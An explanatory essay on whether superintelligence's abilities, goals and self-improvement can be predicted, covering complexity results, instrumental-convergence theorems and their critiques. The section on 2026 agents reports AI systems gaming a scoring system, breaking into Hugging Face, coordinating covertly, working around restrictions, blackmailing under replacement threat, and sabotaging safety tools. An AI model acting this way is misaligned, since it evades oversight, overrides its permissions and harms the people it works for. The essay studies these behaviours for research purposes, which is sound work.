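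Gwern concludes that complexity theory shows only that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. To put a useful limit on AI, someone would have to work out how computing power affects performance on particular tasks, and how that performance affects money, war or politics. Optimists about heuristics would have to work out the same things. Gwern's examples refute the claim that the hardness of problems keeps machines near the human level, but they don't show how far machines can surpass humans in any new field.

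### No free lunch

Another theorem, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, seems to rule out general heuristics. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods that never examine the same candidate twice do equally well on average across all possible problems of a given size.

Two searchers are looking for the highest of 1,000 marked places on a strip of land. One tries places at random, and the other always heads uphill. Going uphill helps a great deal on ordinary hills, but it doesn't help if each place's height is unrelated to its neighbours' heights. It does worse than chance on land arranged to mislead climbers, with the highest peak in the middle of a deep pit. The theorem gives all possible arrangements equal weight, so the gains and losses cancel.

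Some problems occur more often in the world than others. A rule that answers yes or no based on 30 features, each present or absent, must cover about 1.07 billion combinations, so there are 2^(1.07 billion) possible rules. Programs up to a million bits long can express fewer than 2^(1,000,001) of them. Nearly all the rules in the theorem's average are therefore noise, with no pattern short enough to fit in such a program. The processes that produce the shapes of hills, the grammar of languages and the behaviour of chemicals are far more orderly than those rules.

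AIXI avoids the theorem in a similar way, by giving more weight to simple environments. The theorem still rules out a heuristic that works in every possible world. How general a mind can be depends on how much structure real problems share. Human brains have succeeded in fields as recent as quantum physics, which suggests that real problems share quite a lot of structure.

### A proof that learning is intractable

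*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (Iris van Rooij and colleagues, 2024) presented a more recent proof, which seemed to show that nobody could create human-like AI by learning from data. In the proof, an imagined engineer works under very generous conditions. The engineer can draw as many examples as there is time for, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and the engineer may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The task is to produce a program of limited size that behaves as a person might, and the program only has to do so slightly more often than chance.

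They proved that an efficient method that always succeeded at this task could also solve NP-complete problems efficiently, using random choices. If that is impossible, as most theorists believe, no such method exists. They concluded that learning cannot produce human-like AI in practice, because the resources it needs would grow astronomically as situations became more complex.

Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. It lets the pairs of situations and behaviours follow any pattern that a small enough program could produce. For example, the pairs could come from people who answer every question in a strong cipher with a secret key. A method that had to succeed on every pattern would have to break the cipher to predict these people's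 answers from examples, but real people don't behave like that.

Guerzhoy identified two obstacles to repairing the proof. It would need a mathematical definition of "human-like" behaviour, so that the theorem covered only human patterns. It would also have to account for the biases of particular learning systems, since a neural network finds some patterns much more easily than others. Van Rooij's proof is therefore correct about learning in general but doesn't establish its conclusion about people. Children do learn human behaviour, although van Rooij could answer that evolution did much of the learning before they were born. Language models are harder to reconcile with her conclusion, because the theorem only requires a system to do barely better than chance, and they already respond as a person might far more often than that in a huge range of conversations.

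### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Theorists can't yet prove that NP-complete problems are hard, so they often rely on more specific assumptions. Gasarch lists his reasons for believing several of them in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One reason is that many people have looked for fast algorithms without success, which he calls worth noting but not mathematical evidence. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow admitted that nobody could be completely confident in the strongest assumptions, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled some of the most important of these assumptions.

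The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is about a problem called 3-SAT. Suppose a host wants to invite some of n people to dinner, and each condition on the guest list mentions three of them, such as "Ann comes, or Ben comes, or Carl stays away". The problem is to find out whether any guest list meets every condition. There are 2^n possible lists. In August 2026, the fastest known algorithm that works on every input took about 1.307^n steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an online entry about the problem. For 100 people, that is about 4 × 10^11 steps, compared with about 10^30 for trying every list. ETH, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, states that the number of steps must always grow at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. If it is true, better algorithms could slow the exponential growth but never eliminate it.

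In October 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted this. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input, in an effort that produced 14 million tokens, or short pieces of text. Fortnow gives the running time in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that grows only as a power of the formula's length, the number of steps is at most

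2^(C × n × (log log n)/√(log n))

Here C is a constant. The fraction (log log n)/√(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c. That is enough to make ETH false. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction shrinks like this:

| Number of variables n | (log log n)/√(log n) |
|---|---|
| 2^16, or 65,536 | 1 |
| 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19 | 0.75 |
| 2^256, or about 10^77 | 0.5 |
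| 2^1,024 | 0.31 |
| 2^65,536 | 0.06 |

The old record of 1.307^n equals 2^(0.386n). Even if C were 1, the new bound would not beat it until n reached about 2^560, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The real constants are much worse. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimates that Anthropic's bound beats the best earlier algorithms only beyond 2^(2.2 trillion) variables, and lowers this to about 2^(8.6 billion), a number that would take about a gigabyte to write in binary. Majdoddin also shows that a broad class of similar algorithms, including Anthropic's, cannot beat the best earlier algorithms below about 2^6,000 variables, whatever their constants.

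OpenAI's algorithm is no more practical. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it tries every possibility on any input that could fit in a computer's memory. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* that no version of the method will ever beat the solvers engineers already use. The algorithm also doesn't speed up the search for the shortest tour, because translating a tour problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears.

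Theorists had used ETH to argue that many other problems are hard, and most of those arguments need only small changes. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an assumption from 1990. It is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1. The new algorithms are consistent with this claim. With a million variables and c = 0.99, an algorithm that took 2^(n^c) steps would still need about 2^871,000, compared with 2^1,000,000 for trying everything.

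The refutation of ETH is a reason not to treat human experts' failure to find a shortcut as strong evidence that none exists. Experts had looked for a subexponential algorithm for decades, and an AI found one. But the algorithm doesn't let machines solve any formula in practice that they couldn't solve before, so a forecaster who had assumed ETH would still have been right about every 3-SAT problem that anyone will need to solve.

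### Proofs that some barriers are real

The same months also brought proofs that some shortcuts don't exist. One proof concerns matrix multiplication, which combines two square tables of numbers into a third and takes up most of the computing in a neural network. The school method for two n-by-n tables takes about n³ multiplications. By August 2026, researchers had brought the exponent down from 3 to 2.37117. OpenAI reduced it to 2.25 in October and proved in November that no lower exponent is possible. Gasarch writes in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that the possibility of such a proof had never occurred to him.

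For tables with n rows and columns, any method built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. When n is 10,000, that is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the school method. No intelligence can do better using only these operations, so this lower bound is a limit much like Carnot's. But Gasarch notes that nobody has proved the bound for methods that work directly on bits, and a designer could also use approximate arithmetic or a network that needs fewer multiplications.

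The Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI proved in October, limits how well efficient algorithms can approximate some hard problems. Suppose a city wants to put cameras at road junctions so that every street has a camera on at least one end. A simple method is to pick any street with no camera at either end, put cameras at both ends, and repeat until every street is covered. The streets it picks never share a junction, so any solution needs at least one camera for each of them. The method uses two for each, so its total is at most twice the minimum. Theorists had shown that if the conjecture holds, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor, such as 1.99, unless P = NP. That weakens Gwern's point that approximations are often enough, but only for guarantees that cover every possible city. A program may still come very close to the minimum on a real city's street map.

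In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P ≠ NP. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. With 20 rows, each has about 2.4 × 10^18 terms. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes about n³ steps for a table with n rows. The permanent can be used, for example, to count the ways to give n workers one suitable job each. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent eventually exceeds every fixed power of n.

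Hardness proofs, like algorithms, can matter little in practice. Ignoring constants, Anthropic's lower bound for the permanent is n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3). For a table with a million rows, that power is only about 2.7, less than the power of 3 in the school method for matrix multiplication. Nobody knows a practical exact method for large tables, but the theorem doesn't rule one out at that size. In 2004 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda showed how to approximate the permanent efficiently, to any chosen accuracy, when no number in the table is negative. Their method can give a good estimate of the number of ways to assign the jobs.

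The P versus NP problem is still open. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and that no human or machine will prove it in his lifetime, because a proof would have to rule out every possible efficient algorithm and theorists have no good approach. One reader replied that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematics in months, so Fortnow's prediction implies that humans would not have found a proof in centuries either. The answer might matter less for superintelligence than the problem's fame suggests. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or differ from NP while existing solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about.

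### Intuition or exhaustive search

The practical question therefore has to be settled one field at a time. David Manheim, who writes about AI risk, uses board games to contrast problems that reward intuition with problems that need exhaustive search. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo astonished commentators with its 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The program could not have examined every continuation, but it had learned to judge positions, and experts later came to understand the move. In chess endgames, by contrast, computers have worked out perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces by going through all of them, and some of the wins are so long and strange that even grandmasters can't explain them. Greater intelligence gives little advantage there, because the answers come from memory and computing power.

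Manheim applies the contrast to designing viruses or tiny machines. A protein of 300 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, has about 10^390 possible sequences. If choosing a useful sequence is like finding AlphaGo's move, a superintelligence might design things no human could. If it is like solving a chess endgame, a superintelligence would have to search a space too large for any computer.

One sign that a problem has a shortcut is that near misses give information about the answer. A lock with six dials has a million combinations, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 60 tries. Cryptographers design ciphers so that a key with one wrong digit looks no better than a random one. Chemists can often improve an enzyme step by step, because a small change may make it work slightly better. This suggests that near misses give some information in protein design,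 though a completely new function may have no weak version to start from.

Researchers can also test a machine by limiting how much it searches. If a Go program still plays well when it has to play the first move it considers, it has learned a good heuristic. If it plays much worse, it was relying on search, and each further gain will probably need much more computing. The same test would work for a system that designs drugs or proves theorems, and researchers wouldn't need to read the system's algorithm.

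In a few fields we know how much improvement is still possible. Nobody, however intelligent, can shorten that world tour by more than 0.0474% or beat perfect play in a solved endgame. We know of no such limit for persuasion, military strategy or drug design, where a machine's advantage over people would matter far more. Researchers could measure persuasion by having successive models hold conversations of the same length with similar groups of people. If each stronger model changed more minds than the last, there would be shortcuts left to find. If the results levelled off near the level of the best human persuaders, that would suggest people had already found most of them.

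## Does competence fix what a system will want?

Better heuristics would help a machine reach its goal, whatever that goal was, so predicting what a superintelligence would do also requires some idea of what it would want. The most influential answer is that competence does not determine a machine's ultimate goals but does make some of the means to them predictable. Both claims are meant to hold for any design.

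### Many goals, few means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding ways to achieve an end. That skill is as useful for counting the grains of sand on Boracay as for curing a disease. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

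Some people object that a sufficiently intelligent being would see what is worth wanting. Bostrom answers with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be a superb planner. Similarly, a machine could plan superbly but lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral truths, if such truths exist.

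This defence works because the thesis concerns only which minds are possible. It gives no probability that developers will build any particular one, so we can't predict from it alone that a superintelligence would have strange goals.

Bostrom describes three ways to predict a superintelligence's motives. If its designers know how to give it a goal, we can expect it to pursue the goal they chose. If it began as a copy of a human brain, it may inherit human motives, much as Amodei thinks language models pick up personas from human writing. Both methods require knowing how the machine came to exist, but the third requires almost no such knowledge, because it relies on reasons for acting that agents with nearly any goal would have.

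Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom lists five things that such agents would pursue: survival, keeping their final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. A machine that wants only to calculate digits of pi will calculate none after someone switches it off, and probably fewer if someone gives it a different goal, while extra processors would let it calculate more. It therefore has a reason to protect itself even if it places no value on its own existence. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare such a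 machine to a driver, because almost all drivers stop for fuel wherever they are going.

Bostrom attached conditions that later summaries often leave out. Every means to a goal has drawbacks, and sometimes they outweigh the benefits. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. Bostrom also says that powerful rivals complicate the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands. His case is strongest for a machine that has no serious rivals and can acquire resources easily. Even if it wanted only 32 paperclips, it could use more resources to check that it had 32, then check again, as long as it had no better use for them.

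### Counting the goals

The claim that some means help with "a wide range" of goals is hard to test until someone defines the range. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) does this by counting. Suppose a machine must settle permanently in one of three states. States A and B lie behind a door, and the third state is shutdown. The states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, in an unknown order. Each state is the best in two of the six possible orderings, so a machine that always chooses the best state goes through the door in four of the six.

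The proof for larger cases swaps rewards. In any ordering where shutdown has the highest reward, exchanging its reward with A's makes A the best state. Each ordering where shutdown is best is therefore paired with one where going through the door is best, so shutdown is best in at most half of the orderings. The same reasoning applies whenever the options in one direction include a copy of the options in the other.

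In the example, we can swap shutdown's reward with B's as well as A's, so avoiding shutdown is best for a larger share of orderings than the swap with A alone guarantees. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved that this tendency strengthens as we add alternatives whose rewards can be swapped with shutdown's. With three alternatives, avoiding shutdown is best for at least three quarters of the orderings. In Pac-Man, a player who stays alive can reach thousands of end states, so perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

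Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure for a given state is

power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (V − R)

V is the most reward the machine can collect from that state onwards, and R is the reward for the state itself, which the machine can no longer affect. The average is over all the reward functions the machine might have. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, and the fraction converts the total into an amount per step. Suppose each reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A machine that has shut down has a power of 1/2, because that is the average of one such number. A machine that has just gone through the door can choose the better of two states, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

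"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer, for most ways of assigning the rewards. It also proves that a machine that maximises its long-run average reward tends to avoid shutdown, since shutdown is a single state with no way out. The paper only conjectures that such a machine would take resources from people.

Turner and colleagues' results cover machines that choose perfectly in a world with a finite number of states, all of which the machines can observe. Real systems rarely choose perfectly, but the researchers expect the main conclusions to carry over. They acknowledge that designers usually try to choose good rewards, so some orderings are more likely than others.

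### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that predictions of catastrophe need much more than the claim that power is useful for many goals. Many agents might still not pursue it, and it is a much stronger claim that they would pursue it so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people try to rule the world, and most would not enjoy ruling it.

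Turner's theorem supports the claim that staying switched on is useful and that a perfect optimiser would usually do it. The theorem isn't about harm. A machine has power in Turner's sense if it is well placed to get what it wants, so a machine that wanted to save the whales would seek power too.

People who predict catastrophe usually add that developers will fail to give machines the right goals. Thorstad agrees that this will happen to some degree. For example, researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, but it also learned to pursue the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. But he thinks capable systems with broad training will make fewer such mistakes. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours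 to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer is good evidence that the model could identify the right action, but weaker evidence of how it would act with power and a strong reason to do otherwise.

### Dreamland

Thorstad's most damaging objection replaces shutdown with ten harmless states, such as counting different flocks of sheep, which he calls Dreamland. A machine that enters Dreamland can move freely among these states but can never leave. If each of the twelve end states is now equally likely to be the best, the chance that the best one is in Dreamland is 10 in 12. The reasoning used to predict that a machine would avoid shutdown therefore implies that it will enter Dreamland.

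| End states behind the door | End states in the other direction | Share of cases with the best state behind the door |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (shutdown) | 67% |
| 3 | 1 (shutdown) | 75% |
| 99 | 1 (shutdown) | 99% |
| 2 | 10 (Dreamland) | 17% |

Defenders of the counting argument can accept the new prediction, but then developers could easily remove the danger by offering their machines a Dreamland. Or they can reply, more plausibly in Thorstad's view, that a clever machine would see little difference among ten ways of counting sheep, or between counting sheep and being switched off. But if the number of states matters so little to the machine, we can't conclude that it will avoid shutdown merely because shutdown is one state and the alternatives are many.

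The theorem is correct, and Dreamland is consistent with it. But the theorem's result depends on how someone divides the world into states, and the theorem gives no rule for doing so. Similarly, Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI's ranking of agents depends on the choice of programming language. Turner's power measure has the same problem. Although a machine in Dreamland can only count sheep, its power with random rewards is 10/11, compared with 2/3 behind the door.

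Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real machines by swapping rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber. If we add blackmail and murder, there are 24 ways to order the four actions, and 18 of them put a crime first. Yet adding crimes to the list doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. Developers don't train machines by shuffling rewards either.

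In his 2024 version of the critique, Thorstad called this problem designer neutrality. At most, the theorems show what might happen if nobody used any judgement in designing a machine. He also objected that the models assume a machine wise enough to overpower humanity, but represent its mind with simple reinforcement learning, which psychologists consider inadequate for describing human thought. He called this the "wise fool" problem. This objection is weaker against Turner's theorem, which assumes that the machine finds the best action but makes no assumption about how.

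Thorstad concludes that people have tried to derive too much from too little. He thinks a convincing argument would need substantial assumptions about a system's architecture, its ability to learn values and the environments where developers train it. It would also need a clear definition of power, since a machine can be well placed to achieve its own goals without any control over people. On this point his view is close to that of the critics who think predictions require knowing a system's design.

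### Desires chosen at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests instrumental convergence by imagining a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. Each possible outcome gets a number for how much Sia wants it, chosen independently of the others. Gallow then works out which actions those desires would make rational.

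In a single choice between two actions, such as calculating digits of pi and taking over the world's computers, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. For every set of desires that favours one action, an equally probable set favours the other.

With three or more actions, there is a small bias towards those with more predictable results. An action with many possible results has an expected value that averages many random numbers, so it usually falls near the middle. An action with one certain result is more likely to be very good or very bad, and so more likely to be the best. In Gallow's illustration, Sia chooses the three actions with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. This bias doesn't clearly favour anything on Bostrom's list, and it may count against improving one's own mind, because the results are hard to foresee.

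Gallow finds two more biases when one choice leads to another. Sia tends to keep its desires, and it tends to keep later choices open. Suppose Sia can either keep its present desires and choose between prizes a and b tomorrow, or accept new desires that will make it choose a. The three possible outcomes are keeping its desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. Sia keeps its desires if either of the first two is the best. If the values of the outcomes come from the same random distribution, that happens two times in three, as in the example with the door.

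A bias toward keeping choices open can lead a system to risk its own survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to many possible sequences of choices and the safe option to only one, so a Sia with random desires will probably play. It is also unclear whether this bias would make Sia a danger to people, since a world without other people might offer it fewer choices.

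Gallow also points out that an action can be very unlikely even when a system is biased toward it. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but neither is likely. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but is mostly false, and that studying the dangers of AI requires empirical work on what future systems will want, if they want anything.

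*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't even require an agent to preserve its goals. This is compatible with Gallow's result, which shows only that an agent with random desires will often prefer to keep them. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nate Sharadin argues that the instrumental convergence thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that the two kinds of account he examines don't support the dangerous version of the thesis.

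### Replies from the defenders

Defenders of instrumental convergence have a good answer to Gallow, which is that real goals are rarely random sets of unrelated preferences. A machine that wants a million digits of pi will usually prefer two million. Gallow's calculation treats those outcomes as unrelated, so being able to calculate more is as likely to lead to an outcome Sia likes less as to one it likes more. If the goal is to get more of something, resources nearly always help.

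They can also say that the relevant goals are the ones developers have a reason to create. A company has little use for a machine that wants to switch itself off, but would pay a great deal for one that could run a research programme for years, overcome obstacles and find new solutions. Survival and resources help with nearly all such work. This reply also weakens the Dreamland objection, because a machine that counted sheep would not finish the research. But it replaces a claim about all possible goals with one about what companies train machines to do, so the argument loses some of the independence from design that made it attractive.

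The step from seeking power to catastrophe is the hardest to defend. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that a country may seek power without destroying all its competitors, perhaps because it places at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere. Defenders answer that extreme measures would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this answer assumes something about the superintelligence's desires. Greater ability reduces the effort an extreme measure takes, but not how much the machine minds the harm. A superintelligence might find it easy to take a city's entire electricity supply and still refuse because people would freeze.

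Both sides can accept that a machine with a strong open-ended goal and no other values would be extremely dangerous. They disagree about how likely training is to produce one. Turner and colleagues suspect that developers will find it hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad expects that a machine able to overpower humanity could easily learn why it shouldn't. The orthogonality thesis doesn't settle the disagreement, because it implies only that a machine could understand morality and not care about it, and gives no reason to expect any particular kind of training to produce such a machine.

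### What the agents of 2026 wanted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Early reports, such as one in The Decoder, said the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR then investigated with OpenAI's cooperation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system, and stealing answers was a lesser aim.

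In a short summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that some agents also gave other reasons for joining, including getting shared computing infrastructure or credentials. Few agents seemed interested in deceiving humans.

People could have expected part of this from the theory of instrumental convergence. Bostrom had argued that most agents would value information and resources as means to their goals, and these agents sought access they had not been given because they thought it would help them pass. The ones that began to look for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake, so honest work could not succeed and cheating became useful.

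Other parts would have been hard to predict without knowing how the agents had learned and what they believed. Competence doesn't imply that an agent will care more about its score than about the limits of its assignment, but someone who knew that developers use reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks would have had more reason to expect this. The agents also thought the scoring was stricter than it was. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have passed without the attack. An observer who knew their goal and the true scoring rules might therefore have wrongly predicted that they would leave Hugging Face alone.

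Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others, which doesn't fit a simple prediction of self-preservation. Bostrom anticipated something like this in 2012, when he wrote that software agents can easily be copied, so a particular copy may care little about surviving as long as its goals persist. Some of the agents that took such risks also believed that the scoring system would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose.

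Anthropic's models behaved differently in the company's own cybersecurity incidents. In September Anthropic reported that Claude's actions had been misaligned but had never gone beyond trying to solve the assigned exercise. Claude did not coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence, and in some cases it tried to stop the task. This suggests that similarly competent systems can behave quite differently. But the conditions also differed, and Claude might have coordinated if it had found hundreds of other agents working on the same problem.

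Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers milder cases. Claude worked around restrictions on data and tools, exploited a basic software flaw, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than in the earlier incidents. Omohundro and Bostrom would expect an agent that wants to finish a task to work around restrictions. But we would expect the same from a model that had picked up a habit of persistence in training, so we can't tell from these cases which explanation is right.

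The clearest apparent example of self-preservation came from tests in 2025. The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and other misconduct in up to 96% of scenarios, most often when it faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. Models from other companies behaved similarly. These results seemed to support the theory, which had predicted resistance to shutdown years before such models existed.

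Anthropic later traced the behaviour to a more specific cause, internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The text presumably included discussions of instrumental convergence. If so, the theory's successful prediction is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model may have learned the behaviour from people's predictions of it.

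Anthropic says its newer models no longer behave this way, although they are more capable. That counts against the idea that competence alone makes a system resist shutdown. It doesn't refute Omohundro, whose definition allows developers to counteract a tendency. But if ordinary training can remove the tendency, we can't predict whether a given system will have it without knowing about its training.

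Some observed behaviour isn't on Bostrom's list. Anthropic describes models that disobeyed instructions in order to protect another model. In the cheating experiment that Amodei cites, the model also sabotaged safety tools, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. Nobody could have predicted the sabotage just from the model's competence and a goal of scoring highly.

None of these agents tried to take control of humanity. This is only weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave, because today's agents had little chance of succeeding and little reason to try.

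### Evidence that would decide

To test whether a model seeks power as a means to an end, researchers could offer it the same chance to gain extra computing power or authority in two versions of a task, one where the gain would help and one where it wouldn't. Instrumental convergence predicts that the model will take the chance mostly when the gain would help. If the model has instead learned to act like a power-hungry character, it should take the chance about equally often in both versions. For example, rates of 60% when the gain would help and 5% when it wouldn't would favour the first explanation, while 35% in both versions would favour the second.

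Researchers could also train otherwise identical models with and without stories of hostile AI, and reward them for very different kinds of work. If all the models came to resist shutdown and collect resources, the cause would probably be something general about pursuing goals. If only the models that had read the stories behaved this way, knowledge of a system's design would be the better guide to what it will want. Researchers could test Drexler's proposal in the same way, by comparing models trained for limited services with models trained for long, open-ended assignments.

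Neither experiment would show how much harm a model would accept to gain power. To measure this, researchers could run simulations in which the benefit of gaining power stays constant while the harm to people gradually increases, and record the point at which each model refuses. Thorstad's view suggests that more capable models should refuse earlier because they understand the harm better. If models accepted more harm as they became better at planning, his confidence in moral learning would look misplaced.

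Models that detect that they are in a simulation may behave better than they would in real use, so incidents outside planned tests are also important evidence. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. The investigators would ask which motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

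## Can the speed of self-improvement be derived in advance?

AI companies want their systems to do AI research, whatever goals the systems themselves end up with. If better systems speed up the research, and the research produces better systems, the result is recursive self-improvement. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that this would lead to an explosion, but a feedback loop can also die away, as the sound between a microphone and a loudspeaker does unless it comes back louder each time. To predict how fast AI would improve, a forecaster needs to know how much each round of improvement helps with the next, and how long a round takes.

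### A small change in one number

The simplest model makes the rate of improvement depend on the ability a system already has:

dA/dt = k × A^p

A is ability, dA/dt is how fast it grows, k sets the overall pace, and p determines how much extra ability helps with further improvement. When p is 1, doubling ability doubles the rate of improvement, so ability grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. When p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times shrink so quickly that A reaches infinity on a definite date. Starting from A = 1, this takes

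time to infinity = 1/(k × (p − 1))

If k is 1 per year, A reaches infinity in ten years when p is 1.1 and in two years when p is 1.5.

| p | Ability after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 12 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | infinite |
| 1.5 | 4 | infinite | infinite |

After one year, ability is only about 11% higher with p = 1.1 than with p = 0.9, a difference a rough measurement could easily miss. Most people who use such models expect something the equation leaves out to slow growth before ability becomes infinite, though perhaps not until ability has risen enormously.

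It is reasonable to assume, without knowing any design, that better AI researchers make faster progress. That supports the general form of the equation but doesn't give a value for p. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent models derive p from the economics of research. Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips, and A measures how efficiently its AI systems use them. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which speeds up progress by a factor of 2^λ. Here λ is 1 if twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. But doubling A also uses up some of the easier ideas, which slows progress by a factor of 2^β. Together these give

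p = 1 + λ − β

If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, then p is 1.2, and A reaches infinity in five years when k is 1. If β is 0.9 instead, p is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. The values of λ and β depend on how well AI researchers work in large numbers and how many good ideas remain, and neither value follows from the definition of a superintelligence.

### Conclusions that hold on any path

In 2012 Marcus Hutter, who defined AIXI, looked for conclusions that don't depend on how people reach superintelligence, and distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. Suppose software minds live in a simulated world, and faster chips make the whole world run twice as fast. People outside see the minds' history speed up, but the minds notice no change because their clocks have sped up along with their thoughts. None of them has become more intelligent. This holds whether the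 minds began as scanned brains or as programs written by people.

The distinction helps explain Yudkowsky's calculation, in which researchers run on the computers they improve and computing speed becomes infinite after 36 months. Each doubling still takes the researchers 18 months of their own time, so the speed becomes infinite only when measured in outside time.

Hutter also considered whether intelligence has an upper limit. AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, so no machine's intelligence can become infinite on that scale, whatever p is. But we can't work out from this limit how long a machine would take to get near it.

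### What human evolution suggests about returns

In 2013, Yudkowsky tried to narrow down the speed of an intelligence explosion by estimating the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much better a mind gets at thinking when it uses its thinking to improve itself. He compared the problem with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction sustained itself and grew. Fermi understood uranium and neutrons well enough to calculate beforehand that a self-sustaining reaction would become possible between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody understood thinking well enough for a similar calculation, but he hoped to learn whether the corresponding number for AI was below one, slightly above one or far above it.

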